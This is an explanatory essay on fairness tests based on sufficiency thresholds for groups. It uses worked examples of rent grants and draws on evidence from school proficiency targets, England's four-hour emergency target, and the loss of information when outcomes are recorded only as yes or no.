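A sample can confirm that 95 per cent of applicants have enough without showing who the other 5 per cent are. Suppose 50 of the city's 1,000 applicants speak no English, and the programme sends all its letters in English. All 50 miss their deadlines and end the year below the threshold of 10, while the other 950 have enough. The programme passes a test that requires 95 per cent to have enough, although it has failed every member of one group and nobody else.

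Hertweck and colleagues use a case with these proportions to argue that a decision system also needs a test for groups. In their converse case, the groups have equal shares above the threshold, but only 1 per cent of people have enough. For example, if 8 of 800 English speakers and 2 of 200 other applicants have enough, the other 990 people do not.

When everyone has enough, every group's share is 100 per cent, so there is nothing to compare. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that measures of group fairness test whether the remaining failures fall unfairly on some groups, not whether a distribution is just.

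The city still has to decide which groups to compare. If any set of people could count as a group, every imperfect distribution would look unfair, because the 50 people who fall short would be a group in which everybody falls short. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) limits the comparison to socially salient groups, such as those defined by gender or race, where membership plausibly has at least a weak causal influence on the prediction or the outcome. Speaking no English meets that condition here, but a surname beginning with B normally would not.

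### How fairness research came to compare groups

Computer scientists were comparing error rates between groups before 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, ProPublica found that the tool was nearly twice as likely to wrongly label Black defendants high-risk as white defendants. The tool's maker replied that a high score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect model generally cannot be fair in both senses.

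People choosing between the measures needed to know what each was for. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Binns (2017) asked whether fairness should mean giving everyone an equal chance of some benefit or minimising harm to the least advantaged, and concluded that researchers were using the word for various egalitarian ideas.

Kuppler and colleagues examined each of the common measures and reached a similar result. Measures that compare prediction errors apply equal opportunity, by which people with the same true outcome should have the same chance of a correct prediction, whatever their sex or ethnicity. Measures that compare decisions reflect luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities due to luck are unjust. Kuppler and colleagues found no decision measure that captured sufficiency or priority for the worse off.

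Their programme for jobseekers shows why this matters. Suppose discrimination by employers makes women more likely than men to still be out of work in six months. Statistical parity, one of the most common measures of fairness, requires the model to label the same proportion of men and women high-risk. If the agency trains everyone labelled high-risk, it will train the same proportion of each, even though a larger share of women need it. A sufficientarian wants the model to show the difference so that the agency can act on it.

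Measures of error can also miss what a sufficientarian cares about. A model might correctly identify 90 per cent of the people who will find work but only 60 per cent of those who will not. It passes a test based on these measures if both figures are the same for men and women, even though it overlooks 40 per cent of the people who need help. Kuppler and colleagues object that nobody deserves a higher risk of error than anyone else.

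### Three tests for groups

Later papers propose tests that do refer to a threshold. Baumann and colleagues require each group's average utility to reach it:

E(*U* | *a*) ≥ *t* for every group *a*

Here E(*U* | *a*) is the average utility of people in group *a*. Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, repeats this test of group averages.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi helped to write the paper that proposed the average test, but in 2024 they argued that a test of this form does not fit sufficientarianism. They proposed comparing the share of each group that has enough:

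P(*U* ≥ *t* | *a*) = P(*U* ≥ *t* | *b*) for every pair of groups *a* and *b*

They also describe a version that requires each group's share to reach a minimum, *q*, without having to equal any other group's:

P(*U* ≥ *t* | *a*) ≥ *q* for every group *a*

The case against the average test is easy to see with two groups of 100 and a threshold of 10:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 95 people at 10.1, 5 at 0 | 95 people at 9.9, 5 at 20 |
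| Average | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| Average test | Fails | Passes |
| Share with enough | 95% | 5% |

Five people with nothing pull the first group's average below the threshold, and five people with plenty pull the second group's above it. If a person needs 10 to survive, five people die in the first group, whose average fails the test, and 95 die in the second, whose average passes.

The best defence of the average test is that it measures people's prospects. If the members of a group are all alike and nobody yet knows how any of them will fare, the group's average is also each member's expected utility. But this only turns the average test into the *ex ante* approach, which counts Sam as having enough when he has an even chance of 20 or nothing. The members of a group defined by gender or race also never all have identical prospects.

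A group's average can be above the threshold even when many of its members are well below it, as a medical example from Baumann and colleagues shows. A new drug cures a cancer but gives some patients severe side effects. Over the next year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of full health. A treated patient loses 0.8 with side effects and nothing without them. The hospital treats only patients who are more likely than not to avoid side effects. Suppose the threshold is the condition of an untreated patient. If 100 treated patients each have a 60 per cent chance of avoiding side effects, their average loss is 0.32, so the group passes, although about 40 of them will end up well below the threshold. Under the hospital's rule, no group could be expected to fail this test.

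### Equal shares and equal need

Comparing shares avoids this mistake, but it can conflict with treating people in equal need alike. Suppose the city has 100 disabled applicants and 100 others. Without a grant, 60 of the disabled applicants and 20 of the others would fall below the threshold. The city has 40 grants, each enough to bring one person up to the threshold, and gives them only to people who need them.

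| What the city equalises | Grants to disabled applicants | Grants to others | Disabled applicants with enough | Others with enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of grants per group | 20 | 20 | 60% | 100% |
| Chance of a grant for people in need | 30 | 10 | 70% | 90% |
| Share with enough | 40 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

In every row, 160 of the 200 applicants have enough, so the overall share gives no reason to prefer one row over another. The top row satisfies statistical parity but has the fault that Kuppler and colleagues describe, because everyone in need in one group gets help, compared with a third of those in need in the other.

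The bottom row passes the equal-share test, but none of the 20 other applicants in need gets a grant. Without one, each of them is as badly off as a disabled applicant in need, and could fairly ask why belonging to a more secure group should count against them. A minimum share of 80 per cent would also leave them without grants, because only the bottom row meets it.

Baumann and colleagues' method lets the city choose a "claim differentiator", a feature that separates people with different moral claims, and then compare groups only among people with equal claims. If the city compares only applicants who would fall short without a grant, the equal-share test selects the middle row, in which half of the people in need in each group get help.

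The restricted comparison is also incomplete, because it leaves out why disabled applicants are three times as likely to need help. Much of that difference may come from a shortage of accessible flats. The allocation in the middle row seems the fairest way to hand out 40 grants, but the gap between 70 and 90 per cent is still a reason to look at the city's housing. A city should therefore calculate both figures, although it can only estimate who would have fallen short without a grant.

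### An equality test for a sufficientarian aim

It seems odd for sufficientarians, who hold that inequality does not matter in itself, to require that groups fall short equally often. Hertweck and colleagues answer that a theory can use one pattern to distribute benefits and a different one to distribute failures. Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, but this does not settle who should go without when some people will. Rawls also combined two patterns, since he required fair equality of opportunity before applying the difference principle.

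Someone who accepts the negative thesis can consistently use the equal-share test, because inequality among people who have enough never makes a decision fail it. For example, a group of millionaires and a group of people at 10.5 both have a share of 100 per cent. But such a person still needs a reason to care about a gap between the groups' shares.

One reason to compare groups is that a big gap between large groups suggests a cause that somebody could remove, such as letters that some applicants cannot read. The different risks of illness in Mildred's and Meagan's neighbourhoods are evidence in the same way. Someone who thinks the gap would be bad even if nobody could learn anything from it has added an egalitarian principle to sufficientarianism.

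The two reasons lead to different conclusions when the city closes a gap by making people worse off. Suppose two groups of 500 have shares of 95 and 85 per cent. If the city cuts its help to the first group until its share is also 85 per cent, it passes the equal-share test, but 50 more people fall short and nobody has gained. An egalitarian has to call this better in one respect. Someone who treats the gap as evidence sees no improvement, because whatever was holding back the second group is still there. The test result can also get worse when both groups gain. If the shares rise to 98 and 86 per cent instead, the gap grows from 10 points to 12.

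Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is a real fault of many current fairness methods. The methods they examine adjust the cutoff separately for each group, and can close a gap by making the model worse for the group it serves better, or even for everyone. Cancer screening is one of their examples. If a model finds 90 per cent of cancers in one group and 80 per cent in another, lowering the first figure to 80 makes the rates equal, but the model then misses 10 more of every 100 cancers in the first group.

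In Baumann and colleagues' drug example, equalising treatment rates can leave both groups worse off. They suppose that side effects are more common in a minority group, so the hospital treats fewer of its members. To equalise the rates, the hospital would have to treat more minority patients, fewer majority patients, or both. A minority patient with a 40 per cent chance of avoiding side effects can expect to lose 0.48 years of health with the drug and 0.4 without it. A majority patient with a 70 per cent chance can expect to lose 0.24 years with the drug and 0.4 without it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* also reports cases in which constraints meant to make decisions fairer left some subgroups significantly worse off.

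Baumann and colleagues suggest combining equality with a baseline for each group, so that nobody can achieve equality by levelling down. This works when a gap can close without taking anything from anyone. But if the city's budget is fixed, every extra grant to one group means one fewer for the other. Under a strict baseline, a city that started with 20 grants for each group could not move to the fairer split of 30 and 10, because the share of the other applicants with enough would drop from 100 to 90 per cent. A useful rule must forbid losses that help nobody but allow transfers to people in greater need.

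### Minimum shares

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose minimum rates for every group instead of equal ones, and call this "levelling up". For example, a screening programme might have to find at least 85 per cent of cancers in every group. Meeting the minimum can reduce the screening model's accuracy, because lowering the cutoff for calling patients back finds more cancers but also means calling back more healthy people. The minimum-share test similarly sets a minimum for the share of each group that has enough.

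A group that fails this test can pass only if more of its members reach the threshold, so making the other group worse off does not by itself help it pass. If every group meets a minimum share of 95 per cent, so does the city as a whole. But the city can reach 95 per cent while a group within it does not, and the applicants who could not read their letters would fail the group test with a share of zero.

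The drawback of a minimum share is that all the remaining failures may fall in one group. A 90 per cent minimum, to use an example from Hertweck and colleagues, allows shares of 100 per cent in one group and 90 per cent in another. If each group has 500 people, the 50 who fall short all belong to the same group, as in the case of the letters. Hertweck and colleagues say that anyone who regards this as a sign of injustice should check for equal shares instead.

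A city could both require a minimum share for every group and treat a large gap between groups above that minimum as a reason to investigate, which fits the idea that a gap is evidence.

The minimum-share test also allows some levelling down. If the minimum is 85 per cent, an option that puts 98 per cent of one group and 85 per cent of the other above the threshold passes, and so does one that puts 85 per cent of each group above it. Hertweck and colleagues mention a procedure that would distinguish the two. The city would first use the group test to rule out some options, then pick the remaining option that best fulfils its theory of justice. For a sufficientarian city, this would be the option with the highest overall share above the threshold.

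Both share tests are unreliable for small groups. Suppose a group has 20 members and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of having enough. There is about a 26 per cent chance that fewer than 19 will have enough, which would put the group below a 95 per cent minimum. In a city with 20 such groups, at least one would almost certainly fall below the minimum, even if the city had treated everyone alike.

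Comparing only large groups can hide a problem, however. Suppose 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men apply. All the Black men and white women have enough, but only 80 of the Black women and 80 of the white men do. The share is 90 per cent for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants alike, so comparing by sex or by race alone shows no difference. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), which is about AI in education, draws on Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on how both the feminist and the civil rights movements marginalised Black women. Crenshaw's conclusion that looking at one characteristic at a time is not enough applies here too. But each further division makes the groups smaller and the shares less reliable.

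### What group statistics leave out

Hertweck and colleagues call an unfair spread of failures between groups a "structural injustice". The phrase usually has a wider meaning, from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Her best-known example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy finds another flat but cannot afford the three months' rent the landlord wants in advance. Nobody she has dealt with has treated her unfairly or broken a rule. For Young, the injustice is that ordinary decisions by landlords, developers, employers and planners together put many people at risk of homelessness.

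Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, argues that the current scope of algorithmic fairness does not cover injustice of this kind, because a single metric cannot capture "power structures and social dynamics". Hertweck and colleagues agree, and say they use the term only for what a decision system's data can show.

The equal-share test does not account for which group has the power. It treats a 10-point gap the same whether the group that falls short is one that landlords have turned away for generations or one that owns most of the flats. *Beyond "Fairness"* quotes Hanna and colleagues' complaint that such criteria "deny the hierarchical nature" of racial groups by making race mathematically comparable. The shares also depend on who records a person's race. A clerk who goes by appearance may put an applicant in a different group from the one the applicant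 would name, which changes the shares of both groups.

The effect of a decision system also depends on its surroundings. *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (2022), which uses healthcare as its case study, argues that the injustice lies in how AI systems interact with other social factors to worsen existing inequalities. For instance, a clinic's model might be equally accurate for two groups but still widen the gap between them if only one group can take time off work for the appointments it recommends.

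A city can also pass all three tests while the injustice continues. Suppose landlords routinely refuse applicants from one of two groups of 500, and the city makes up for this with grants. In each group, 475 people end the year with enough and the other 25 are only slightly short. Of those 475, 200 needed a grant in the group that landlords refuse, compared with 25 in the other. Both shares are 95 per cent, but without the grants they would be 55 per cent in the refused group and 90 per cent in the other. If the city also published the second pair of figures, people could see how much more one group depends on the programme. To find out why, someone would have to examine how landlords choose their tenants, which the programme's records don't cover.

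## What happens when a system is told to raise the share above the threshold

So far the city has mostly used the share above the threshold to judge grants it had already made. It could also include the share in its rule for awarding grants, which would then affect who gets help.

The city could do this by making the share its objective and trying to get as many people as possible to the threshold with the money it has. Or it could make the share a constraint on another goal, such as spending as little as possible while ensuring that at least 95 per cent of applicants have enough. If the share is only a check, the city calculates it only after making the decision.

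### Minimum access in public transport

Public transport planning has examples of all three uses. "Enough" there usually means that people can reach places like a workplace, a school or a doctor without too much trouble. *A public transit network optimization model for equitable access to social services* (2021) describes a route-design method from 2002 whose objective combined travel times with the share of passengers who could reach their destination with no more than two transfers. A designer who cared only about that share would reroute a line through a large suburb, where the new route might spare hundreds of people a third transfer, before sending a bus to a hamlet of forty.

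Some transport researchers want to entitle everyone to a minimum level of access, which would make sufficiency a constraint. According to *Defining and implementing a sufficient level of accessibility* (2023), which draws on interviews, planners would need an explicit standard to guide investment, land use and services. Such standards are rare, even though planners increasingly measure access. A planner might hesitate to adopt one because it restricts the pursuit of efficiency and low costs. In *Handling social considerations and the needs of different groups in public transport*, Hrelja, Levin and Camporeale describe these goals as competing with social benefits.

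The Västra Götaland region in Sweden has set basic levels of public transport for sparsely populated areas. *Examining the links between public transport provision, suppressed travel and (in)sufficient accessibility* (2025) checks whether these levels are sufficient by surveying residents of these areas. Young people were significantly more likely to report suppressed travel, meaning trips they wanted to make but did not. A region that counted only the places with the required buses would miss this.

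### Fifteen units for five people

Suppose that 5 of the 100 applicants to a small rent programme are below the threshold, by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15 units, and that the programme has 15 units to give out. (The threshold here is 20, because nobody with a level of zero or more can be 15 units short of 10.)

Bringing a person up to the threshold costs that person's shortfall. If a plan lifts someone who is 8 short and leaves out someone who is 2 short, swapping them lifts as many people and saves 6 units. A director who wants the largest possible share should therefore start with the person who has the smallest shortfall and work upwards until the money runs out. Here the four smallest shortfalls add up to 15 (1 + 2 + 4 + 8), so four people reach the threshold, and the person who is 15 short gets nothing.

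| | Lift as many people as possible | Give all 15 units to the worst off | Minimise squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfalls left | 0, 0, 0, 0, 15 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 0 | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4 |
| Share with enough | 99% | 96% | 95% |
| Total shortfall left | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Sum of squared shortfalls | 225 | 85 | 53 |

The total shortfall gives no reason to choose one plan over another, because each unit reduces it by one wherever it goes. If we square the shortfalls before adding them, giving everything to the worst-off person scores better than lifting the other four. Giving the worst-off person 11 units and the next worst-off 4 scores better still, but nobody reaches the threshold under that plan, so the share stays at 95 per cent.

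In *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, Bourguignon and Fields (1990) proved the general result for how a government should spend a fixed budget to reduce measured poverty the most. They assume that it knows everyone's income, can pay any amount to any poor person and cannot take money from the poor. If it measures poverty by the share of people below the line, it should spend the whole budget on the richest of the poor. The same holds for the Foster–Greer–Thorbecke measures with a power *a* below 1. If *a* is above 1, it should raise the poorest people to a common income, which will be below the line unless the budget is large enough to end poverty. If *a* is exactly 1, every split among the poor reduces measured poverty equally, as long as no one is paid more than they need to reach the line.

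Without the ban on taking money from the poor, the director in the example could raise the share by making the worst-off person poorer. With only 14 units, she could lift three people above the threshold and leave the fourth one unit short. If she could take that unit from the worst-off person, the share would rise to 99 per cent.

Sen's index, which weights each shortfall by rank, can favour a mixture of the two policies. Bourguignon and Fields trace this to the credit it gives for lifting someone over the line, which stays above zero even if the person was only a cent below. In the rent programme, two plans tie for first on Sen's index. One lifts four people over the line and leaves the fifth 15 short, and the other lifts three and leaves the remaining two 7.5 short each.

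Using the share as a constraint has the same result if the other goal is to save money. If the council demands a share of 99 per cent at the lowest cost, the director will spend 15 units on the same four people. If it demands 95 per cent, she does not have to spend anything, because 95 of the 100 applicants already have enough.

Working from predictions, as a real city must, does little to solve this problem. Suppose a grant would raise one applicant's chance of having enough from 60 to 95 per cent, and a much poorer applicant's from 5 to 25 per cent. The first grant adds 0.35 to the expected number of people with enough and the second adds 0.2, so a city that maximises the expected share helps the better-off applicant. Ranking applicants by risk alone, as the Allegheny models do, would put the poorer one first.

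Helping the person closest to the threshold first makes sense for a good like Frankfurt's medicine but is hard to defend for rent money, because the person who is 15 short has only 5 units left to live on.

### Schools and the pass mark

The director in this example cares only about the share. Teachers and doctors have other motives, so they might not behave like her.

The best-known evidence that systems told to raise the share above a threshold sometimes help people near it more than those far below it comes from American schools. The No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law introduced in 2002, judged schools largely by the percentage of pupils who scored at or above a proficiency standard. Chicago had adopted a similar system in 1996. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, compared pupils tested after each reform with pupils who had similar earlier scores but were tested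 before it. After both reforms, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the least academically advantaged.

We would expect this if teachers concentrated on pupils who could pass with a little help. Another possible explanation is that pupils who are far behind are harder to teach whatever the incentives, and so would have gained least from any reform. Neal and Schanzenbach could separate the two explanations because the standards were stricter in some grades and years than in others. Their results suggest that teachers shifted their attention towards whichever pupils were near the current standard.

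Booher-Jennings (2005), in *Below the bubble*, studied how teachers made these choices, which test scores alone cannot show. Staff at an urban elementary school in Texas diverted resources to "bubble kids", the pupils they thought were on the threshold of passing the state test. Booher-Jennings calls this "educational triage" and argues that the teachers were trying to create the appearance of improvement. A study of one school cannot show how common the practice was, but it does show that teachers who presumably cared about all their pupils could knowingly choose whom to help by how close each was to the pass mark.

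The share of pupils who pass is officially a check that the state calculates after the teaching is over, but it works as an objective when teachers know in advance that severe penalties depend on it. In Texas today, if a school has unacceptable ratings for five years in a row, the state must pursue closing it or replacing the district's elected board. The Chicago and Texas findings are therefore a warning about any published share with penalties attached, including one that nobody meant to maximise.

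The findings don't show that counting pupils above the threshold did more harm than good. Pupils in the middle learned more, or at least scored higher. The Chicago study found no gains among the weakest pupils, but it didn't find that they lost ground.

### The four-hour target in English hospitals

A target for emergency departments in England had a much better result. From 2004, public hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the required share to 95 per cent in 2010. By 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week had to pay about $300 for each patient who had waited longer than four hours, compared with an average payment of about $140 for treating a patient. Managers whose hospitals repeatedly missed the target were likely to lose their jobs.

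One medical student complained that staff knew patients by how long they had been in the department, and that a name lit up "like a Christmas tree" after three hours. If counting always made care worse, it should have done so here.

In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used data on 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013 and found that the target reduced deaths. Every hospital was subject to the target, and nobody had kept systematic records of waits before it, so there was no obvious comparison group. But a graph of waiting times has a huge spike just before four hours, and they used the rest of the curve to estimate how many patients would have left at each point without the target. They then compared the death rate among patients who left just before four hours with the rate expected for that mix of patients.

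Among patients whom the target affected, the average wait fell by 21 minutes, or 8 per cent. The 30-day death rate fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent of the expected rate. After a year the reduction in deaths was about 3 per cent. In the 2019 version of the paper, Gruber and colleagues put the cost at around $43,000 per year of life saved.

The method assumes that the patients whom doctors hurried through were similar to those who waited as long as the hurried patients would have. The two groups were similar in age and in how often they arrived by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, but this would make the method underestimate the fall in deaths. It is also reassuring that deaths fell substantially in conditions where quick treatment matters, such as strokes, while deaths from cancer did not change significantly.

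Hospitals distorted their decisions to meet the target. Affected patients were about 12 per cent more likely to be admitted, yet inpatient procedures and lengths of stay did not rise significantly, so many of the extra admissions seem to have been made to end the recorded wait. Doctors also moved effort from some newly arrived patients to those who had waited nearly four hours, but their help with waiting patients still saved lives.

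A count worked better here than in Chicago, probably in part because the good at stake was a shorter wait. Waiting an hour less helps a patient with an undiagnosed stroke even if the doctor's only aim is to meet the time limit, and speeding up care for everyone near the limit also reaches patients whose danger nobody has noticed. The staff also had less need to choose whom to help than a teacher with a full class and a few spare hours, who has to leave somebody out. Gruber and colleagues estimate that only three or four patients in a hospital were approaching the limit at any one time, with about as many doctors on duty.

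The high required share may have helped too. A hospital that can leave only one patient in twenty waiting more than four hours cannot focus only on the easiest cases. In the rent programme, a required share of 100 per cent would cost 30 units, but it would bring everyone up to the threshold, including the worst-off person.

Formally, the target was a constraint, because hospitals had to reach 95 per cent while treating patients as well as they could. But managers and doctors told the researchers that hospitals aimed every day for the highest proportion they could achieve, so the target was also partly an objective. The study is good evidence that pressure to raise a share can help people. It does not compare the target with one based on, say, total hours waited, so it cannot show that setting a target for the share was the best way to apply the pressure.

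Such a target gives hospitals a reason to neglect patients who have already waited longer than four hours, because treating them sooner no longer improves the share. The length of these patients' waits still matters. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports a study of more than 5 million patients in England, which found one extra death for every 82 people whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after they arrived.

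### Adding a second measure or a second threshold

Only some of the shortfall measures that the city could publish beside the share would help the person who is 15 short. The total shortfall is 15 under every plan for the rent programme, so it can't be used to compare them. The sum of the squared shortfalls would help because it differs between plans. A council that saw a share of 99 per cent next to a sum of 225, when 53 was possible, would have a reason to ask who was still short and by how much.

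If the council wants the director to pursue both figures at once, it also has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The table below gives the lowest possible sum of squares for each number of people she might lift:

| People lifted to the threshold | Shortfalls left | Sum of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4 | 53 |
| 1 | 2, 4, 4.5, 4.5 | 60.5 |
| 2 | 4, 5.5, 5.5 | 76.5 |
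| 3 | 7.5, 7.5 | 112.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 225 |

Lifting the first person adds 7.5 to the sum of squares, while lifting the fourth adds 112.5. Many people would accept the first trade and refuse the last. A council that requires a share of at least 98 per cent, and tells the director to minimise squared shortfalls within that limit, will get the plan that leaves two people 7.5 short. The share works much better as a constraint here than it did when the other goal was to save money.

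Texas has added other measures to its school ratings. According to the Bush Center's *Two minute take 2026 Texas school and district report cards* (2026), 30 per cent of a rating depends on narrowing gaps between groups of pupils, and the other 70 per cent depends on the higher of the school's achievement and progress scores. Rewarding progress gives teachers some reason to help a pupil who is far from the pass mark. But if a school's achievement score is the higher of the two, a small improvement in its progress score doesn't raise that part of its rating.

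A second, lower threshold avoids the need for weights. Suppose everyone in the rent programme must have at least 10 units before any money goes towards lifting people to 20. The worst-off person has 5, so the first 5 units go to that person. The director uses 7 of the remaining 10 to lift the three people closest to 20. The last 3 cannot lift the fourth, who needs 8, so the director may as well give them to the worst-off person, who ends with 13. Three people reach the upper threshold instead of four, and the sum of the squared shortfalls is 113, almost the lowest possible with three people lifted.

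The council has to set the lower threshold carefully. A threshold of 5 units would change nothing, because the worst-off person already has that much. A threshold of 10 units would also change nothing if only 99 per cent of applicants had to reach it, since 99 of them already do. Hospitals could use a second limit in the same way. If they also had to deal with every patient within eight hours, staff would have a reason to hurry for someone who had already waited five hours.

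## What is lost when outcomes are recorded as yes or no

If a hospital records only whether each patient left within four hours, it cannot later apply an additional eight-hour limit to past cases. To do that, it needs a record of how long each patient waited. The rent programme has the same problem if it records only whether each person has enough.

### When a yes or no is enough

Sometimes recording more than yes or no would be useless. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a disease that one pill cures. Half a pill has no effect, and a second pill adds nothing. The doctor can record each patient as 1 (cured) or 0 (not cured) without leaving out anything that matters to the patient's health.

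In the pill case, every level below the threshold is equally bad, and every level at or above it is equally good. Hertweck and colleagues use this case to justify treating people's outcomes as yes or no in their group test for sufficientarianism in general. But that step is sound only for goods that meet the same strict condition.

Survival is close to being a yes-or-no outcome. Two patients who die have the same outcome, however much medicine each received. But survivors' outcomes may differ a good deal, as when one recovers fully and another lives for two months in pain.

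Literacy is a yes-or-no matter only for a particular task. A person either can or cannot read the dose on a medicine bottle, and nearly being able to read it may be no help. Reading ability in general is a matter of degree. Someone who can read a bus timetable but not a tenancy agreement is better off than someone who can read neither, and worse off than someone who can read both. A census that records only whether people can read will capture at most one of these differences.

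Recording only whether people reach a threshold loses nothing that matters for justice if all shortfalls are equally bad and gains above the threshold do not matter for justice. Someone who accepts the negative thesis already holds the second view, even though extra money above the threshold improves most people's lives. Whether all shortfalls are equally bad depends on the good being measured. For income they are not, because each extra unit below the threshold buys food or heating.

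Diseases other than the one in the example often vary by degree, as income does. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that two groups can have the same rate of a disease while one has it more severely. Records that show only whether each person has the disease would miss this difference.

### How the cutoff changes the gap between groups

Suppose that health scores in two groups follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The average is 0 in the first group and −0.5 in the second, and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, is 1 in both. The groups are therefore half a standard deviation apart. The gap between their shares above a cutoff depends on where the cutoff is:

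| Cutoff | First group above | Second group above | Gap in shares | Second group's failure rate ÷ first group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 97.7% | 93.3% | 4.4 points | 2.9 |
| −1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 points | 1.9 |
| −0.25 | 59.9% | 40.1% | 19.7 points | 1.5 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 9.2 points | 1.1 |

The gap is largest when the cutoff is −0.25, halfway between the two averages, because many people in both groups are close to it. At −2, few people in either group fall short, so the gap is small, but members of the second group are almost three times as likely to fall short. A health minister could describe the inequality at that cutoff as four percentage points while a critic called it nearly threefold, and both would be correct.

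Both figures are correct. If −2 is the level at which people have enough, then 4.4 more people in every 100 fall short in the second group, and a sufficientarian has good reason to care about that difference. But it is a mistake to treat the gap as a measure of how far apart the groups are, or to report it at a cutoff that nobody has defended.

Changes over time are even easier to misread. Suppose the cutoff stays at 1 and both groups improve by one standard deviation three times in a row. The distance between the groups stays the same, but the gap between the shares above the cutoff goes from 9 percentage points to 19, then 15, then 4. An official would conclude from the first two figures that the second group was being left behind, and from the last two that the policy was closing the gap.

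Ho (2008), in *The problem with “proficiency”*, examined American schools under the No Child Left Behind Act and showed that the percentage of proficient pupils gives a limited and unrepresentative picture of trends in test scores, gaps between groups, and changes in those gaps. The distortion is hard to correct from the percentages alone, because they do not show how many pupils are near the cutoff.

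The normal curve makes the arithmetic easy, but real scores rarely follow it exactly. The American Institutes for Research (2021) say the percentage shows clearly how many pupils are above a given score, but warn that its faults get worse when scores are not normally distributed. Percentages are also hard to compare between American states because, according to Bellwether's *Proficiency Confusion*, states define proficiency differently. The report also says that states move their cutoffs over time, so a state's percentage can rise without any pupil having learned more. Illinois still includes the percentage in its school ratings, and Gatta, in guidance for the state's school board members, reminds them that proficiency is a "policy construct".

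### Errors near the threshold

A small mistake in measuring someone's level can change their recorded outcome from 1 to 0. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the rent programme's survey is right on average, but its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit.

| True level | People | Correct record | Chance of a wrong record | Expected wrong records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
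| 9.5 | 100 | 0 | 31% | 31 |
| 10.5 | 200 | 1 | 31% | 62 |
| 13 | 650 | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |

About 94 of the 1,000 applicants are recorded on the wrong side of the threshold, and nearly all of them are within half a unit of it. The mistakes do not cancel out, because twice as many people are just above the threshold as just below it. The city would report that about 82 per cent of applicants have enough, when the true share is 85 per cent.

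Adding up shortfalls instead would still leave an error in the total, because a mistake can give someone at 10.5 a shortfall they do not have, but it cannot give anyone a negative shortfall to offset it. The recorded total would be about 260 units, when the true total is 200. Keeping levels helps with individual cases. If the survey records 9.8 for someone who really has 10.5, a caseworker can see that the result is close to the threshold and check it, but they could not see this from a recorded 0.

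Automated scoring has the same weakness. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had four AI models score 572 CVs from 0 to 100 for fit with a job, and turned each score into "fit" or "not fit". They ran each model seven times on identical CVs. One model, Laya, gave the same scores every time. GPT-6 Luna's scores for the same CV varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 4 points, and 5.6 per cent of its labels differed from its usual label for that CV. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 1.4 points and 1.7 per cent.

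The effect on shortlists was much bigger. Ul Haq and colleagues also shortlisted the five highest-scoring CVs in each pool of candidates. On average, almost 30 per cent of the CVs on GPT-6 Luna's usual shortlists dropped out in any one run, partly because its coarse scores produced many ties around fifth place. For a candidate near the cutoff, a variation of 4 points in 100 can determine whether anyone reads the application.

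### What a yes-or-no record costs in evidence

Cutting a scale in two loses information even when the measurements are perfect. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston (2006) warn medical researchers that splitting a variable at its median reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, as much as discarding a third of the data would.

If people's levels follow a normal distribution, recording only whether each person is above the median keeps about 64% of the information. The correlation between a person's level and the yes-or-no record is √(2/π), or about 0.8, and the share of information kept is roughly the square of this. A thousand yes-or-no records therefore give about as much information as 640 records of people's exact levels.

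Recording outcomes as yes or no loses much more information when the threshold is far from the middle of the distribution, as it is for any programme in which most people have enough. Suppose the city is comparing a new scoring rule with the old one, and the new rule raises everyone by a fifth of a standard deviation. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance, the city needs about 390 people under each rule if it compares average levels, about 620 if it compares shares above the old median, and about 2,000 if it compares shares above a threshold that 95 per cent of people already reach. With 1,000 applicants a year, the city could easily conclude from the last comparison that the better rule had made no difference.

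That calculation assumes everyone gains equally. A rule that helped only people just below the threshold might clearly raise the share of people above it but barely change the average. A sufficientarian can easily focus on those people and overlook everyone else, so the city should compare both the share and the average.

Altman and Royston add that splitting people into two groups hides the shape of a relationship. If illness rises steeply only among the very poorest, comparing everyone below the threshold with everyone above it will show that poverty and illness go together, but not the level of poverty at which illness starts to rise steeply. In one study of liver disease patients, a model that used the exact level of bilirubin, a pigment in the blood, explained 31 per cent more of the variation than one that split patients at the median.

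### Data that arrive already cut in two

A city can avoid these losses by recording the levels it measures. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning have often had only yes-or-no data. For years, their most popular table of personal data was UCI Adult, which records whether each of 48,842 people in a 1994 American survey earned more than $50,000. More than 300 papers on fairness had used it by the time Ding, Hardt and colleagues traced its source and recovered the actual incomes (*Retiring Adult*, 2021).

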